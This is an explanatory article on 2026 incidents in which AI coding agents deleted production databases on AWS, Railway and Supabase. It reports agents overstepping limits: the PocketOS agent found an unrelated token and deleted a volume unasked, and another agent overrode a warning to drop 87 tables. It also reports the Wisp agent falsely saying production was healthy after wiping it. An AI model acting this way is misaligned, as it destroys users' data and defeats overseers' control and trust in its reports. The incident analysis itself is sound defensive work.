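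By default, the state file sits in the folder where the user runs Terraform. Grigorev's was still on his old computer, though he thought he had moved it to S3, AWS's file storage, where any computer with his login could have read it.

### How the live platform got into the record

Grigorev was moving the website of AI Shipping Labs, a community he was building. He planned to copy the existing site to AWS, move the domain name, test a new version on a separate address, and switch over only when everything worked.

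He decided to manage the new site in the same Terraform project as the course platform. Claude Code advised him to create a separate one, but he overruled it because sharing a private network and a gateway server would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He told Rootly that the project's state file already covered both the development and production versions of the course platform. He works alone and had seen no point in separating them.

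At about 10 p.m. he let Claude Code run "plan" and then "apply" from his new laptop, which had no state file. He expected five or six new objects, but the plan listed about a hundred. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so it started creating them before he worked out what was wrong. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. The agent explained, correctly, that Terraform had no record of any existing system. By then AWS held a partial duplicate of the course platform alongside the real one.

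To remove the duplicates, Grigorev asked the agent to identify the new objects with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he said he had also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, on his old computer, he archived the Terraform folder, including the real state file, and copied the archive to the laptop. He believed the cleanup had finished, so he pointed the agent to the archive to help it compare the new objects with the old.

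Claude Code unpacked the archive into the folder it was working in, and the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing. A few minutes earlier, the state file had listed only the duplicates. Now it listed the live platform and, since it was older than the duplicates, presumably none of them. Grigorev wanted to delete the duplicates, but a "destroy" command would now delete the platform and leave any remaining duplicates in place.

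Terraform has a check against this kind of mix-up. HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking* explains that every state gets a unique ID when Terraform creates it. Terraform's command for uploading a state won't overwrite one that has a different ID. But the agent had unpacked files into a folder without using Terraform, so the check never ran.

Some of the duplicates were hard to delete one at a time. Claude Code proposed running "destroy" instead, saying that Terraform had created the objects and that removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". That would have been good advice if Terraform had still been using the earlier state file. The command ran at about 11 p.m., and soon afterwards Grigorev found that the course site would not load.

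Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* gives a different reason for the command. It says the agent followed the newly arrived state file and destroyed everything in order to set it up correctly. Grigorev, who was watching the agent, describes no such plan. In both his accounts, the agent was still trying to remove the duplicates.

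### What Grigorev had approved

Grigorev's two accounts differ slightly on how the command came to run. In his post, the agent announced that it would run "destroy" and he did not stop it. In the interview, the agent asked, and he thought, "Let's nuke it." In both accounts, he saw the command and let it run. He believed it would delete the duplicates because he didn't know that the state file had changed.

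The agent did two things he had not asked for. It unpacked the archive over the working files, although by his account he had offered the archive only for comparison, and it later suggested "destroy". Unpacking the archive mattered more, because it made "destroy" dangerous. If he did tell the agent to leave production alone, the command also broke an explicit instruction. Still, the agent acted much less independently here than at SaaStr, where Lemkin had forbidden any changes.

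Grigorev could have prevented the deletion at several points. If he had put the new site in a separate project, a "destroy" command there would not have reached the course platform. Reading the plan before applying it would have revealed the missing state file before any duplicates existed. In the interview, he said he later made the mistake of telling the agent about the archive before checking that the cleanup was done. He said if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked his production state into that folder and then run "destroy".

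Terraform can preview a "destroy" command by listing everything the command would delete. It can also limit the command to a single named object. Either option might have prevented the deletion, but neither Grigorev nor the agent appears to have used them.

Normally, Terraform shows such a list anyway and asks for confirmation. Firefly, a company that sells tools for managing cloud systems, reproduces the prompt, which warns that "there is no undo". But in his timeline, Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, an option that skips this step, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. Claude Code's own permission requests were also off. According to Nolan, some programmers prefer to let the agent decide more for itself, partly because it saves time.

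A permission request might not have saved the database. If it had shown only "terraform destroy", Grigorev would probably have agreed, since he did agree to that command. The full list would have been more useful because it would have named the production database, but only if he had read it before the command ran. An agent can also answer Terraform's confirmation prompt itself, as a former AWS employee pointed out on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion of the post under the title *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026).

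### Why the snapshots went too

Grigorev was not worried at first. RDS, the AWS service that ran his database, made a snapshot every night, so he expected to lose less than a day's data. He opened the list of snapshots and found it empty. The service's event log showed that the latest backup had been made, but when he clicked on it, nothing opened.

By default, deleting an RDS database also deletes its automatic snapshots, which Grigorev told Rootly was completely new to him. Automatic snapshots therefore protect against a damaged table or a bad update, but not against someone deleting the database. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database two months later, on a different hosting service.

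RDS can also take and keep a final snapshot when it deletes a database. The former AWS employee described this as the default, but a request can turn it off, and Grigorev writes that the request in his case was clearly to delete everything. AWS support confirmed that the database and all the snapshots were gone from his account. It then found a snapshot on its own side that he could not see.

It is unclear what kind of snapshot this was. Grigorev concluded that AWS keeps its own copy after a customer deletes a backup. That would be a kind of soft delete that only AWS staff could reverse. The former employee was surprised, saying that AWS could almost never recover deleted data because it promises customers that deleted data is gone. He guessed that support had found an ordinary final snapshot, in which case Grigorev would have needed help only to locate it.

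The guess fits poorly with the rest of the story. A final snapshot appears among the manual snapshots in the customer's console, according to a guide for engineers at the UK's Ministry of Justice. Grigorev checked the console twice and saw none, and AWS needed an internal escalation and most of a day to make the snapshot visible. But Grigorev mentions no gap in that Thursday's submissions, which favours the guess. The last nightly snapshot was already most of a day old when the database disappeared, so restoring it should have lost them. A hidden copy still seems the likelier explanation, though in either case Grigorev had not arranged for the snapshot and could not have counted on it.

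### The recovery and the extra 10%

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries from every course on the platform. Grigorev began planning how to continue the data engineering course while he waited for AWS, as its students were on the final modules. He had no plan for the older courses, and their records would have been lost for good.

He could not report the problem at first because his account did not include technical support. At about midnight he upgraded to a business support plan, under which AWS promises a reply within an hour when a production system is down. The plan added about 10% to his AWS costs, hence the title of his post. Support answered in about 40 minutes. He spoke with an engineer by phone for up to an hour, and the engineer then passed the case to an internal team.

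Grigorev rebuilt the servers and the network in the meantime. This went fairly quickly because the configuration files still described them, and he simplified the design as he went. Terraform could also create a new database, but only an empty one, because configuration files don't contain a database's records.

AWS restored the snapshot at about 10 p.m. on 27 February, roughly a day after the deletion. Grigorev created a database from it and checked the table of students' answers, which held 1,943,200 rows. The platform then came back online.

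He had put the new site in the old project to save $5 to $10 a month. The support plan adds 10% to his AWS bill. He doesn't say how large the bill is, but if it is more than $100 a month, the plan costs more than he hoped to save.

### What he changed

Grigorev writes that after restoring the database, he stopped letting agents execute Terraform commands. He now generates a plan, reads it, and runs the commands himself. A caption in the copy of his post kept as the AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026) suggests a slightly looser rule, in which Claude Code runs "plan" with a permission prompt and every Terraform action needs explicit approval. The difference matters little if he reads each request, because "plan" deletes nothing.

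While waiting for AWS, he had moved the state file to S3 so that switching computers could no longer leave Terraform with an empty record. Doing this earlier would have prevented the duplicates and the cleanup that went wrong, but it does not limit what "destroy" can delete. If anything, a shared state file gives Terraform a full list of the live system on whichever computer he uses. He later addressed that problem by putting AI Shipping Labs in a separate Terraform project, as Claude Code had advised.

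During the same wait, he turned on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS, and set up backups in S3 that neither the database nor Terraform controls. He had never fully tested restoring his old backups, so he automated a test. Each night, a program builds a database from the latest automatic backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check it. The program then stops the copy and deletes the previous night's. If production fails, he can start the copy and send users to it.

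In the post, Grigorev was considering separate AWS accounts for development and production at AI Shipping Labs. By the time of the interview, he had kept everything in one account because he thought two would be too much work for one person. He said a larger team should use separate accounts, so that an agent working on development can't reach production. He described someone else's coding agent that was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. His own deletion protection can also be bypassed, since anyone with sufficient access can switch it off from the command line. He accepts that risk because he now has backups he trusts.

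## A Cursor agent and the PocketOS database, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, to take reservations and payments and keep track of vehicles and customers. The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud platform, and a single request to Railway deleted the database and its backups.

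The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The post had more than 6.8 million views by 29 April, according to the ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, published the company's reply the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both posts print the same command, so the two accounts agree on how the database was deleted.

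### From a staging task to a production database

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning its login or key was not the one the system expected. Crane doesn't say what the task was or which credential failed. An engineer would normally correct the credential or ask a colleague for the right one. The agent, which nobody had asked to delete anything, tried to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

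The agent needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then used curl, a common program for sending web requests, to contact Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. The request consisted of the token, the operation name (volumeDelete) and the volume's ID, with no reference to staging or production.

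Crane puts the time at nine seconds. He also calls it a "9-second API call", so the figure probably doesn't include the search for the token.

It is less clear why a deletion meant for staging erased production data. In its "confession", which is weak evidence of why it acted, the agent said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared a volume ID. Railway's guide for programmers, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, makes a shared ID plausible. It distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and the deletion request specifies the volume. If PocketOS's staging and production databases were two instances of one volume, a single request could have erased both. Or the agent may have mistakenly used the ID of a separate production volume. Abdelwahab writes only that the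 agent deleted "a production volume".

### A token for managing domains

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a site. He writes that he had no idea it also permitted every other operation in Railway's API, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. He says he would never have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab confirms that it was an account token, the broadest kind Railway offers, which covers everything in the user's account.

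Crane goes further and claims, partly wrongly, that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power, and that customers can't restrict one by environment. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token, including a workspace token for one team's projects and a project token that customers can limit to a single environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

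Crane is right that customers could not restrict a token by operation, which was the restriction he needed. Railway's tokens differ in where they work, but a token for managing domains should also be limited in what it can do. PocketOS's custom domains presumably led to its live service, so the token had to work in production. A project token for production would have kept the agent out of Crane's other projects, but it could probably still have deleted the production volume. With the tokens Railway offered, the surest protection was to keep the token where the agent could not read it.

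Some reports misidentify the token. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) calls it an AWS key, but the command went to Railway's API with a Railway token. AWS lets customers restrict a credential to particular operations, so a reader of the article could conclude that PocketOS had ignored this option, which Railway did not offer.

### Immediate deletion through the API

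Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's command-line tool had the same delay, according to a company statement in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). Deletions through the API took effect immediately. If the agent had used the dashboard or the command-line tool, which Railway designed for people, the data would have been recoverable for two days.

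Ten days before the deletion, Railway's guide for programmers still listed this API request under "Delete a volume", with a warning that it would permanently delete the volume and all its data. That listing gives a different impression from Railway's description of the route as a "legacy endpoint", which suggests that customers no longer had reason to use it.

Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, probably in the same way as PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee cited the documentation and explained that the API request deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard. The employee did not describe the difference as a fault. Railway had therefore documented the behaviour that destroyed PocketOS's database.

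### Backups that depended on the volume

Railway's volume backups are copy-on-write snapshots. Each one shares unchanged data with the live volume instead of duplicating the whole disk, and the system stores extra data only when something changes. This makes snapshots quick to create and saves storage, but they also depend on data they share with the volume they protect.

Crane writes that Railway keeps the backups in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared together. He cites a line in Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and complains that the company buried it. The line was already in the list of caveats that Railway published with its description of the backup feature in February 2026. At least one customer had worried about the problem months before the PocketOS deletion. In the forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*,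 tlonny wrote that they often wiped test volumes and feared wiping production by mistake and losing the backups too. Another user replied that there seemed to be no way to prevent it.

The backups could reverse a faulty update, so Crane is too harsh in calling them useless against every failure that matters. But they had the same weakness as Grigorev's automatic snapshots at AWS, which disappeared with his database.

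Crane's account of where the backups were may also be wrong. According to Abdelwahab, the request caused a "cascading delete on the model", which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. A cascading delete removes a record and every record that depends on it. "Model" almost certainly means Railway's records of what each customer owns, not an AI model. If so, Railway's system removed its entries for the backups, but the backup data may have remained on disk for a time.

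Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, in case hardware fails or it loses a data centre. It makes these whether or not a customer has set up backups. Crane's post doesn't mention them, and he seems not to have known they existed.

### The weekend without records

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old. Crane doesn't say where it came from, but it must have been stored outside the deleted volume. Restoring it got the software running again, but all reservations and new customer accounts from the previous three months were missing.

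On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, email confirmations and payment histories held by Stripe, their payment processor. Some of these firms had used PocketOS for five years. Stripe was still charging those that had joined in the past 90 days, although their accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out.

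Crane's "30+ hours" is the time between the deletion and his post, during which Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. News reports often describe the episode as 30 hours of chaos or downtime, but PocketOS was already running on the old backup when he wrote the post, so the software may have been down for less than 30 hours. The missing records were unavailable for about two days.

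### What Railway restored, and when

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway then recovered the deleted database. Chandler's article, published on 4 May, reports that PocketOS ultimately had to recover from the old backup and still had significant gaps in its data. That was true when Crane wrote his post but was out of date by May.

According to Leib, Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April, after Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, sent him a direct message. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the announcement with the date 27 April. Time zones probably explain the difference, since late Sunday in the United States is already Monday in Europe.

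Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, and Crane has confirmed that Railway recovered it. Railway hasn't said how old the recovered copy was, or whether it came from the disaster backups or the snapshots that had seemed to be gone. If the copy was a few hours old, the last entries before the deletion could be missing, but nobody has reported this. PocketOS would also have had to combine the recovered data with whatever the rental firms had entered over the weekend.

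Crane and Cooper say the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. Most of the two days was therefore spent waiting for the right person to act. Sarah Bedell, who works in marketing at Railway, told Chandler that a support engineer had thought somebody was already working on the ticket.

This explains much of the delay, but Crane writes that he notified Cooper and another senior employee publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. He quotes Cooper's reply that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" but doesn't say when it came. Later in the same post, he complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. Cooper may have seen the first message without realising that Crane still didn't have his data.

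Support staff may also not have known that they could offer the disaster backups. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April had asked for any copy in Railway's infrastructure, even a low-level one, and the employee's reply began by calling the deletion permanent. PocketOS lost its volume through the same kind of deletion request, but Railway recovered the data.

### The companies' positions

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected every customer with production data on the platform. Before the recovery, he wrote that he had contacted lawyers, and he urged other customers to reconsider using Railway. His tone had softened by the announcement, in which he thanked God for the data and wrote that he had always loved Railway's tools.

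He criticized Cursor, citing its claim that its "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that would damage production environments. He also listed earlier failures. In December 2025, for example, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. An agent had deleted files and stopped running programs after its user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

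Crane says PocketOS had explicit safety rules in its project settings, but the one quoted in the agent's confession is narrower than he suggests. It forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks changes to code, and the request to Railway was not a git command. Chandler quotes the rule in full, but the article's opening paraphrase leaves out "git", which makes the rule appear to prohibit what the agent did. The agent still acted far outside its task, and it apparently also had a general instruction never to guess. A written rule against deleting cloud resources would have been clearer, although the model could have violated that too.

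Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands. We therefore can't tell from his post whether Cursor's guardrails failed or he had turned off the approval step himself.

He also stressed that he was using the best model available, to head off the reply that he should have bought a better one. Chandler notes that Claude Opus 4.6 stopped being Anthropic's flagship in mid-April, about a week before the deletion. There is no evidence that its successor would have behaved differently.

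Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" and said the customer had granted it a token with full permissions. "Granted" is misleading, because both Crane and Abdelwahab write that the agent found the token in a file, although Crane was responsible for leaving it there. Cooper told ABC News that Railway took data very seriously, had fixed the endpoint, and was already developing most of the improvements it was discussing with Crane.

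The phrase "rogue customer AI" also makes the event sound harder to foresee than Cooper himself seems to believe. In *Railway*, a Latent Space interview released in May, he said that an AI agent allowed to repair production systems without safe ways to copy data and test changes would destroy the production database: "It's not a matter of if, but when." By that standard, an API that let one request erase a volume and its backups was not ready for agents.

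In his first reply to Crane, Cooper had said that Railway had "evals" for this, or automated tests of how an AI behaves. According to Abdelwahab, Railway runs such tests on its own agent, which also holds destructive changes for the user to review. These tests don't protect against another company's agent that calls the API directly.

Crane was especially angry that Railway had promoted its MCP server the day before the deletion. MCP is a standard way of connecting AI tools to other services, and Crane argued that Railway had built its server on the same unsafe permissions. Abdelwahab replies that the server uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach, and offers only a fixed set of tools, so an agent cannot "go rogue". That claim is too confident, since an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use. The agent at PocketOS didn't use the MCP server, and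 access to the server would not have prevented it from using a token it found on the computer.

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have made a public statement about the incident. ABC News asked both for comment. Live Science also asked Anthropic, but had not received an answer when it published *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Tom's Hardware had seen nothing from either company by the time the data was restored.

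Leib's article twice confuses Cursor and Railway, which are separate companies. It calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor" and says Cursor now uses the safeguards that Railway announced after the incident.

### Whether an API can ask for confirmation

Crane wants vendors to make destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving the deletion by text message or email. Programmers who discussed his post online found the first idea odd, because programs use an API without a person present and there is no screen on which to type a confirmation. Railway could require the volume's name in the request, but an agent could supply it as easily as any script. Abdelwahab adds that customers' automated deployment scripts depend on the API carrying out each authorised request.

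This is a good objection to typed confirmation. It is weaker against approval by text message or email, because the agent may have no access to the owner's phone or inbox. But requiring such approval would stall any script that deletes volumes unattended, such as one that clears test databases every night. Railway could require approval only for production volumes, though it would first need a reliable way to identify them.

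Limited tokens and delayed deletions avoid the difficulty. If Crane's token had permitted only changes to domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, and other customers' scripts would have worked as before. With a delay, Railway accepts the request immediately but keeps the data for 48 hours, so scripts don't have to wait for anyone. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so he would have had almost all of that time to reverse it.

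### Railway's fixes and the remaining gaps

Within days, Railway added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through the API, matching the delay in the dashboard, and also delayed the deletion of the backups. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the change to customers on 1 May and attributed it to this kind of incident. Railway's staff confirmed the new delay in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread that began with a link to Crane's post. Another participant said scoped keys would be nice too.

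Abdelwahab promised to reconsider how customers create tokens, so that it would be obvious what access each token gives. He also described Guardrails, a feature that lets administrators block certain actions by other members of a workspace. Cooper had called the feature "very topical" the day before. At the time it had only two policies, both about making services reachable from the public internet, and neither would have blocked a deletion.

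The delay appears not to cover wiping, which empties a volume without deleting it. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help on the forum after replacing a production volume on 7 May. The reply said that Railway emails a restoration link when a customer deletes a volume, but indicated that this would not help if the customer had wiped it instead. An agent that wiped a volume might therefore still cause immediate data loss.

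The API's response can also mislead. In August, a customer complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API reported success without mentioning the 48 hours. The volume was still listed, so the customer thought the deletion had failed and repeated it several times. The customer also found that the dashboard does not show volumes with no service attached, so the customer could not see or cancel the deletion there. An agent that reads only the success message might tell its user that the data is permanently lost, as Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin.

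Railway still advises customers not to rely on volume backups to recover a lost volume. Its guide for the widely used Postgres database, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, repeats that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. It recommends also exporting the database regularly to separate storage, and says these exports are the only copies that survive the deletion of a volume or project. It suggests practising a restore and recording how long it takes and how old the copy is. PocketOS's own copy was about three months old. The guide doesn't list Railway's disaster backups among a customer's options, so customers should not count on being rescued as PocketOS was.

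According to Railway's *Public API*, customers still can't restrict a token to particular operations, only to a workspace or to one environment of a project. An account token can still do anything its owner can do. Railway recommends account tokens for "personal scripts, local development", so they are likely to end up on the computers where developers run coding agents.

Railway invalidated every user token on 21 October after attackers broke into its systems in an unrelated incident (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). Any forgotten tokens in old files stopped working, but an account token created since then can still delete every volume in the account.

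## Claude Opus 5 and a Supabase database, July 2026

In July 2026, a developer trying Claude Code for the first time lost the database behind a personal website within about ten minutes. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a mode called Ultracode. The database was on Supabase, a service that hosts databases for apps. The developer described the loss on Reddit under the name Alone_Ad_3375. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to 28 July and quotes the developer's complaint that the "dumb models" used earlier on the project had never wiped the database.

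Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), gives a fuller account based on the post. The title comes from the agent's message to the developer. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and let Claude explore the code, run commands, and fix problems with the database's structure and contents by itself. Claude had direct access to production, with no restricted account and no approval step. Unlike the agent at PocketOS, which had to search for a token, Claude was supposed to be working on the database.

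Claude wrote some temporary programs and ran several commands in Prisma, a tool that connects apps to their databases. One of the commands cleared all 22 tables. A few minutes later, Claude wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then told the developer what it had done.

The tables had held almost 130 tool entries, 21 comparison set-ups, user accounts, reviews and likes. The site was a personal project, not a critical service, so no company lost data, but its users lost their accounts and reviews at least for a time. Backups restored only part of the data. The developer recovered more from other sources and had to rebuild and refill the site. The AI Incident Database reports that most of the content was eventually restored. The tool entries were probably easier to replace than the reviews, which other people had written.

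StackGen published its report in August, and nothing shows that it counted a case this recent.

### Migrations and resets

A database's schema is its tables, their columns and the links between them. Programmers who change an app often have to change the schema too, for example by adding a column for phone numbers to the table of users. A migration is a file of commands that makes such a change. Programmers keep these files in a folder, and running them all in order on an empty database should reproduce the current schema, but not the records.

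A programmer describes the tables the app needs, and Prisma compares that description with the result of the existing migrations and writes a new migration to make the missing changes. It also checks whether the development database still matches the migrations. If somebody has changed the database by hand, the two differ, which engineers call schema drift.

One remedy is a reset, which drops every table and runs the migrations again from the beginning. This quickly tidies up a development database full of test records. Prisma's guide for version 6 tells programmers who have changed a database by hand to expect a prompt to reset it. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls the reset command historically the worst offender in deletions by agents. Madden, who leads the engineering team behind Prisma's open-source software, says older versions suggested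 a reset whenever the database was in a state they couldn't manage. By his account, Prisma stopped offering resets in version 6.5.

A reset runs on the database specified in the connection string, which programmers often keep in a file named .env beside the code. If somebody has left the production string there, the reset erases customers' records.

### The shadow database

Prisma has to run a folder of migrations to determine what structure they will produce, and it does this in a second, temporary database called the shadow database. According to Prisma's guide, it reruns the whole migration history there, reads the resulting structure, and compares that with the real database.

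Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards. Some cloud hosts don't allow this, so the programmer has to set one up and give Prisma its connection string. Prisma then keeps that database but empties it at the start of each run, without asking for confirmation. The guide warns programmers not to use the same string for the real and shadow databases, because that "might delete all the data in your database".

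Claude ran Prisma's "migrate diff", a command that sounds safe because it compares two schemas and prints the changes needed to turn one into the other. When one of the two is a folder of migrations, though, the command also needs a shadow database, and Claude gave it the connection string for production. Prisma emptied the production database and began rebuilding it from the project's migrations folder.

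That folder was out of date. It had never included the tables for blog posts and API keys, so those two disappeared completely. The other 20 presumably came back empty.

According to Antipov's headline, Claude confused production with a test environment. That is possible, but Claude may instead have identified the database correctly without recognizing that the command would empty it. Clearly labelling the production database would help only with the first mistake.

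The project was probably using Prisma 6 or earlier, since Prisma 7 removed this command's option for naming a shadow database. Users of Prisma 7 can still name one in a configuration file, and Prisma's guide for that version repeats the warning. Moving the setting makes a hasty mistake less likely, because an agent has to edit a file instead of adding a few words to a command.

### The same mistake at Wisp and on Railway

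Claude Code had already wiped a production database in almost the same way at Wisp, which sells software for publishing blogs. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July, reconstructs the event from the database and Claude Code's session logs.

Wisp's staff noticed the problem when a returning user got a new account. The users table held three rows, all created after the wipe. The Postgres database had no record of mass deletions, and its statistics showed that the tables were new. Tables that Prisma didn't manage were intact, which suggested that a Prisma command was responsible. A search of nearly 2,000 session logs found the command. The agent had supplied the production connection string twice, once as the database to inspect and once as the shadow database. The command ran at 14:32:39 UTC, according to the log, and the first new account appeared 72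 seconds later.

Just before running the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was completely healthy. These notes are better evidence than an apology, because the agent wrote them before anyone asked it to explain a loss. They suggest it knew it was connected to production and misunderstood the command. Opus 5 may have made the same mistake, though it noticed the damage and reported it within minutes.

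Wisp's two articles differ on how the agent got access. The investigation says the agent picked up owner-level credentials from a leftover .env file in the folder where it was working. *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* describes a team that granted production access after the agent had done well in staging. That article also claims the agent had no way to know that the difference between staging and production mattered. This is too generous, since the agent could have read the warning in Prisma's documentation.

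People make this mistake too. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post by azarapersi on Railway's support forum, describes running "migrate diff" with the production connection string as the shadow database and losing every table in a live business's database. The post mentions no agent, though one might have suggested the command. The database had been through 66 migrations and had no backups. Railway replied automatically that it could not restore data lost through a user's own actions, and that customers could turn on volume backups for the future.

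### The 87 dropped tables

Madden also cites a case in which an agent dropped 87 tables after a request about one field in a schema. He links to a report on Claude Code's public issue tracker, so the agent was presumably Claude Code. According to Madden, the .env file pointed to production, and the agent overrode a warning.

He blames the wording of these tools' error messages. When a warning stops a command that no person is watching, the message often includes the option that skips the warning. One of his examples includes an instruction to add "--accept-data-loss". An agent trying to complete the command follows such instructions.

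Madden doesn't name the tool or the database's owner, and he doesn't say when the incident happened or whether the owner recovered the data. This makes the case much harder to assess than the Supabase one. If his account is right, the failure was also of a different kind, because this agent went ahead despite a warning, whereas Prisma gives no prompt before emptying a shadow database.

### Prisma's argument

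Madden published his article on 30 July, two days after the Supabase wipe, which he uses as an example. "These catastrophic failures aren't really agent failures," he writes. "They're tool failures." In his view, database tools have for decades been designed for users who know what they are doing, and users have been blamed for any loss. He thinks agents make the same mistakes as beginners, only faster.

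The shadow database is the best evidence for this. A command whose name suggests a harmless comparison could erase a live database without asking for confirmation, and it apparently misled a person as well as two agents. Prisma could have made the command refuse any shadow database that already held records, or at least ask first.

The 87 tables fit the argument less well. Madden himself writes that agents often don't respect warnings and will bypass a protection that blocks their goal. That is a fault in the agent's behavior, even if a badly worded error message makes it worse.

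Madden also claims that most data loss caused by agents comes from a handful of commands for changing schemas, but he gives no count. The reported deletions at PocketOS, AWS and DataTalks.Club don't support this, since none involved such a command. He lists the DataTalks.Club deletion among his opening examples, although a safer migration tool would not have prevented it.

Madden's article promotes his company's new product, Prisma 8, which was about to reach its first release candidate (a near-final version for testing). He reports no trials comparing how often agents lose data with the old and new versions, but he is unusually frank about the faults of the earlier software.

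Prisma had tried warnings first. In August 2025, Prisma (2025) announced that version 6.15 detects several popular agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, and requires explicit confirmation before they can force a reset. Prisma (2026) extended the check to a second destructive command on 17 July, eleven days before the Supabase wipe, and announced that an agent could no longer "opt into data loss" without the user's consent. Neither announcement mentions "migrate diff", a command for comparing schemas. The check covers commands that Prisma's developers recognised as destructive, so it is of little use when they have not recognised that a command can destroy data.

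### What Prisma 8 prevents

Prisma 8 plans a migration by comparing two versions of a contract, which describes the tables an app needs. It does this without connecting to any database. Because it needs no shadow database, there is no setting for one where someone could enter the wrong connection string. This would have prevented the losses on Supabase, at Wisp and on Railway if everyone involved had used the new version.

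Prisma 8 also has no reset command. A programmer can still update a development database directly with the "db update" command, but it stops if a change would destroy data. If a person is present, it asks for confirmation. Otherwise it refuses and lists the tables or columns that it would drop. The "-y" option accepts only the changes in that list, whereas the older "--accept-data-loss" option accepted any data loss the command caused.

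Each database has a marker recording which version of the contract it matches. Each migration has a starting version and an ending version, and it runs only on a database at the starting version. Prisma checks the database before and after each step. When adding a phone number column, for example, it first confirms that the column is missing and afterwards that it exists. If the second check fails, Prisma cancels the migration and leaves the database unchanged. It also labels every step that destroys data, so that reviewers and automated tests can find it.

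Madden says the marker stops a migration run with the wrong connection string, but it does so only if the two databases are at different versions. The marker shows a database's structure, which can be the same in development and production. Suppose a programmer writes a migration that drops a table and means to try it in development. Production will often be at the version the migration starts from, because the programmer plans to release the change there later. If the .env file contains the production string, the versions match and the migration runs on production.

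The "-y" option leaves another gap. Madden argues that "db update" can only move a database towards its contract, so emptying the database would require emptying the contract first, where reviewers could see the change. But a contract can be wrong or out of date, as the migrations folder was in the Supabase case. If the contract omits two tables that exist in production, "db update" would presumably list both for deletion, and an agent could accept the list with "-y". In the 87-table case, the agent would have seen a list of all 87 tables before dropping them. Such a list is far more informative than a general warning, but Madden describes nothing that makes an agent wait for a person.

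### Direct access to the database

An agent that has the connection string can connect to the database without Prisma and drop a table, either by sending the command directly or by writing a short program that does so. Opus 5 was already writing temporary programs during its session. An agent could also run an older version of Prisma, which still has the reset command.

Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that has the database credentials from doing this. Prisma 8 is meant to make its own commands the easiest route for agents by installing instructions for them in the project and giving safer advice in its error messages. It can also block some dangerous queries from the app, such as one that deletes every row in a table, but only if they pass through Prisma. If an agent changes the structure of the database some other way, Prisma doesn't report the mismatch until the next time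 somebody runs a check, and the data may be gone by then.

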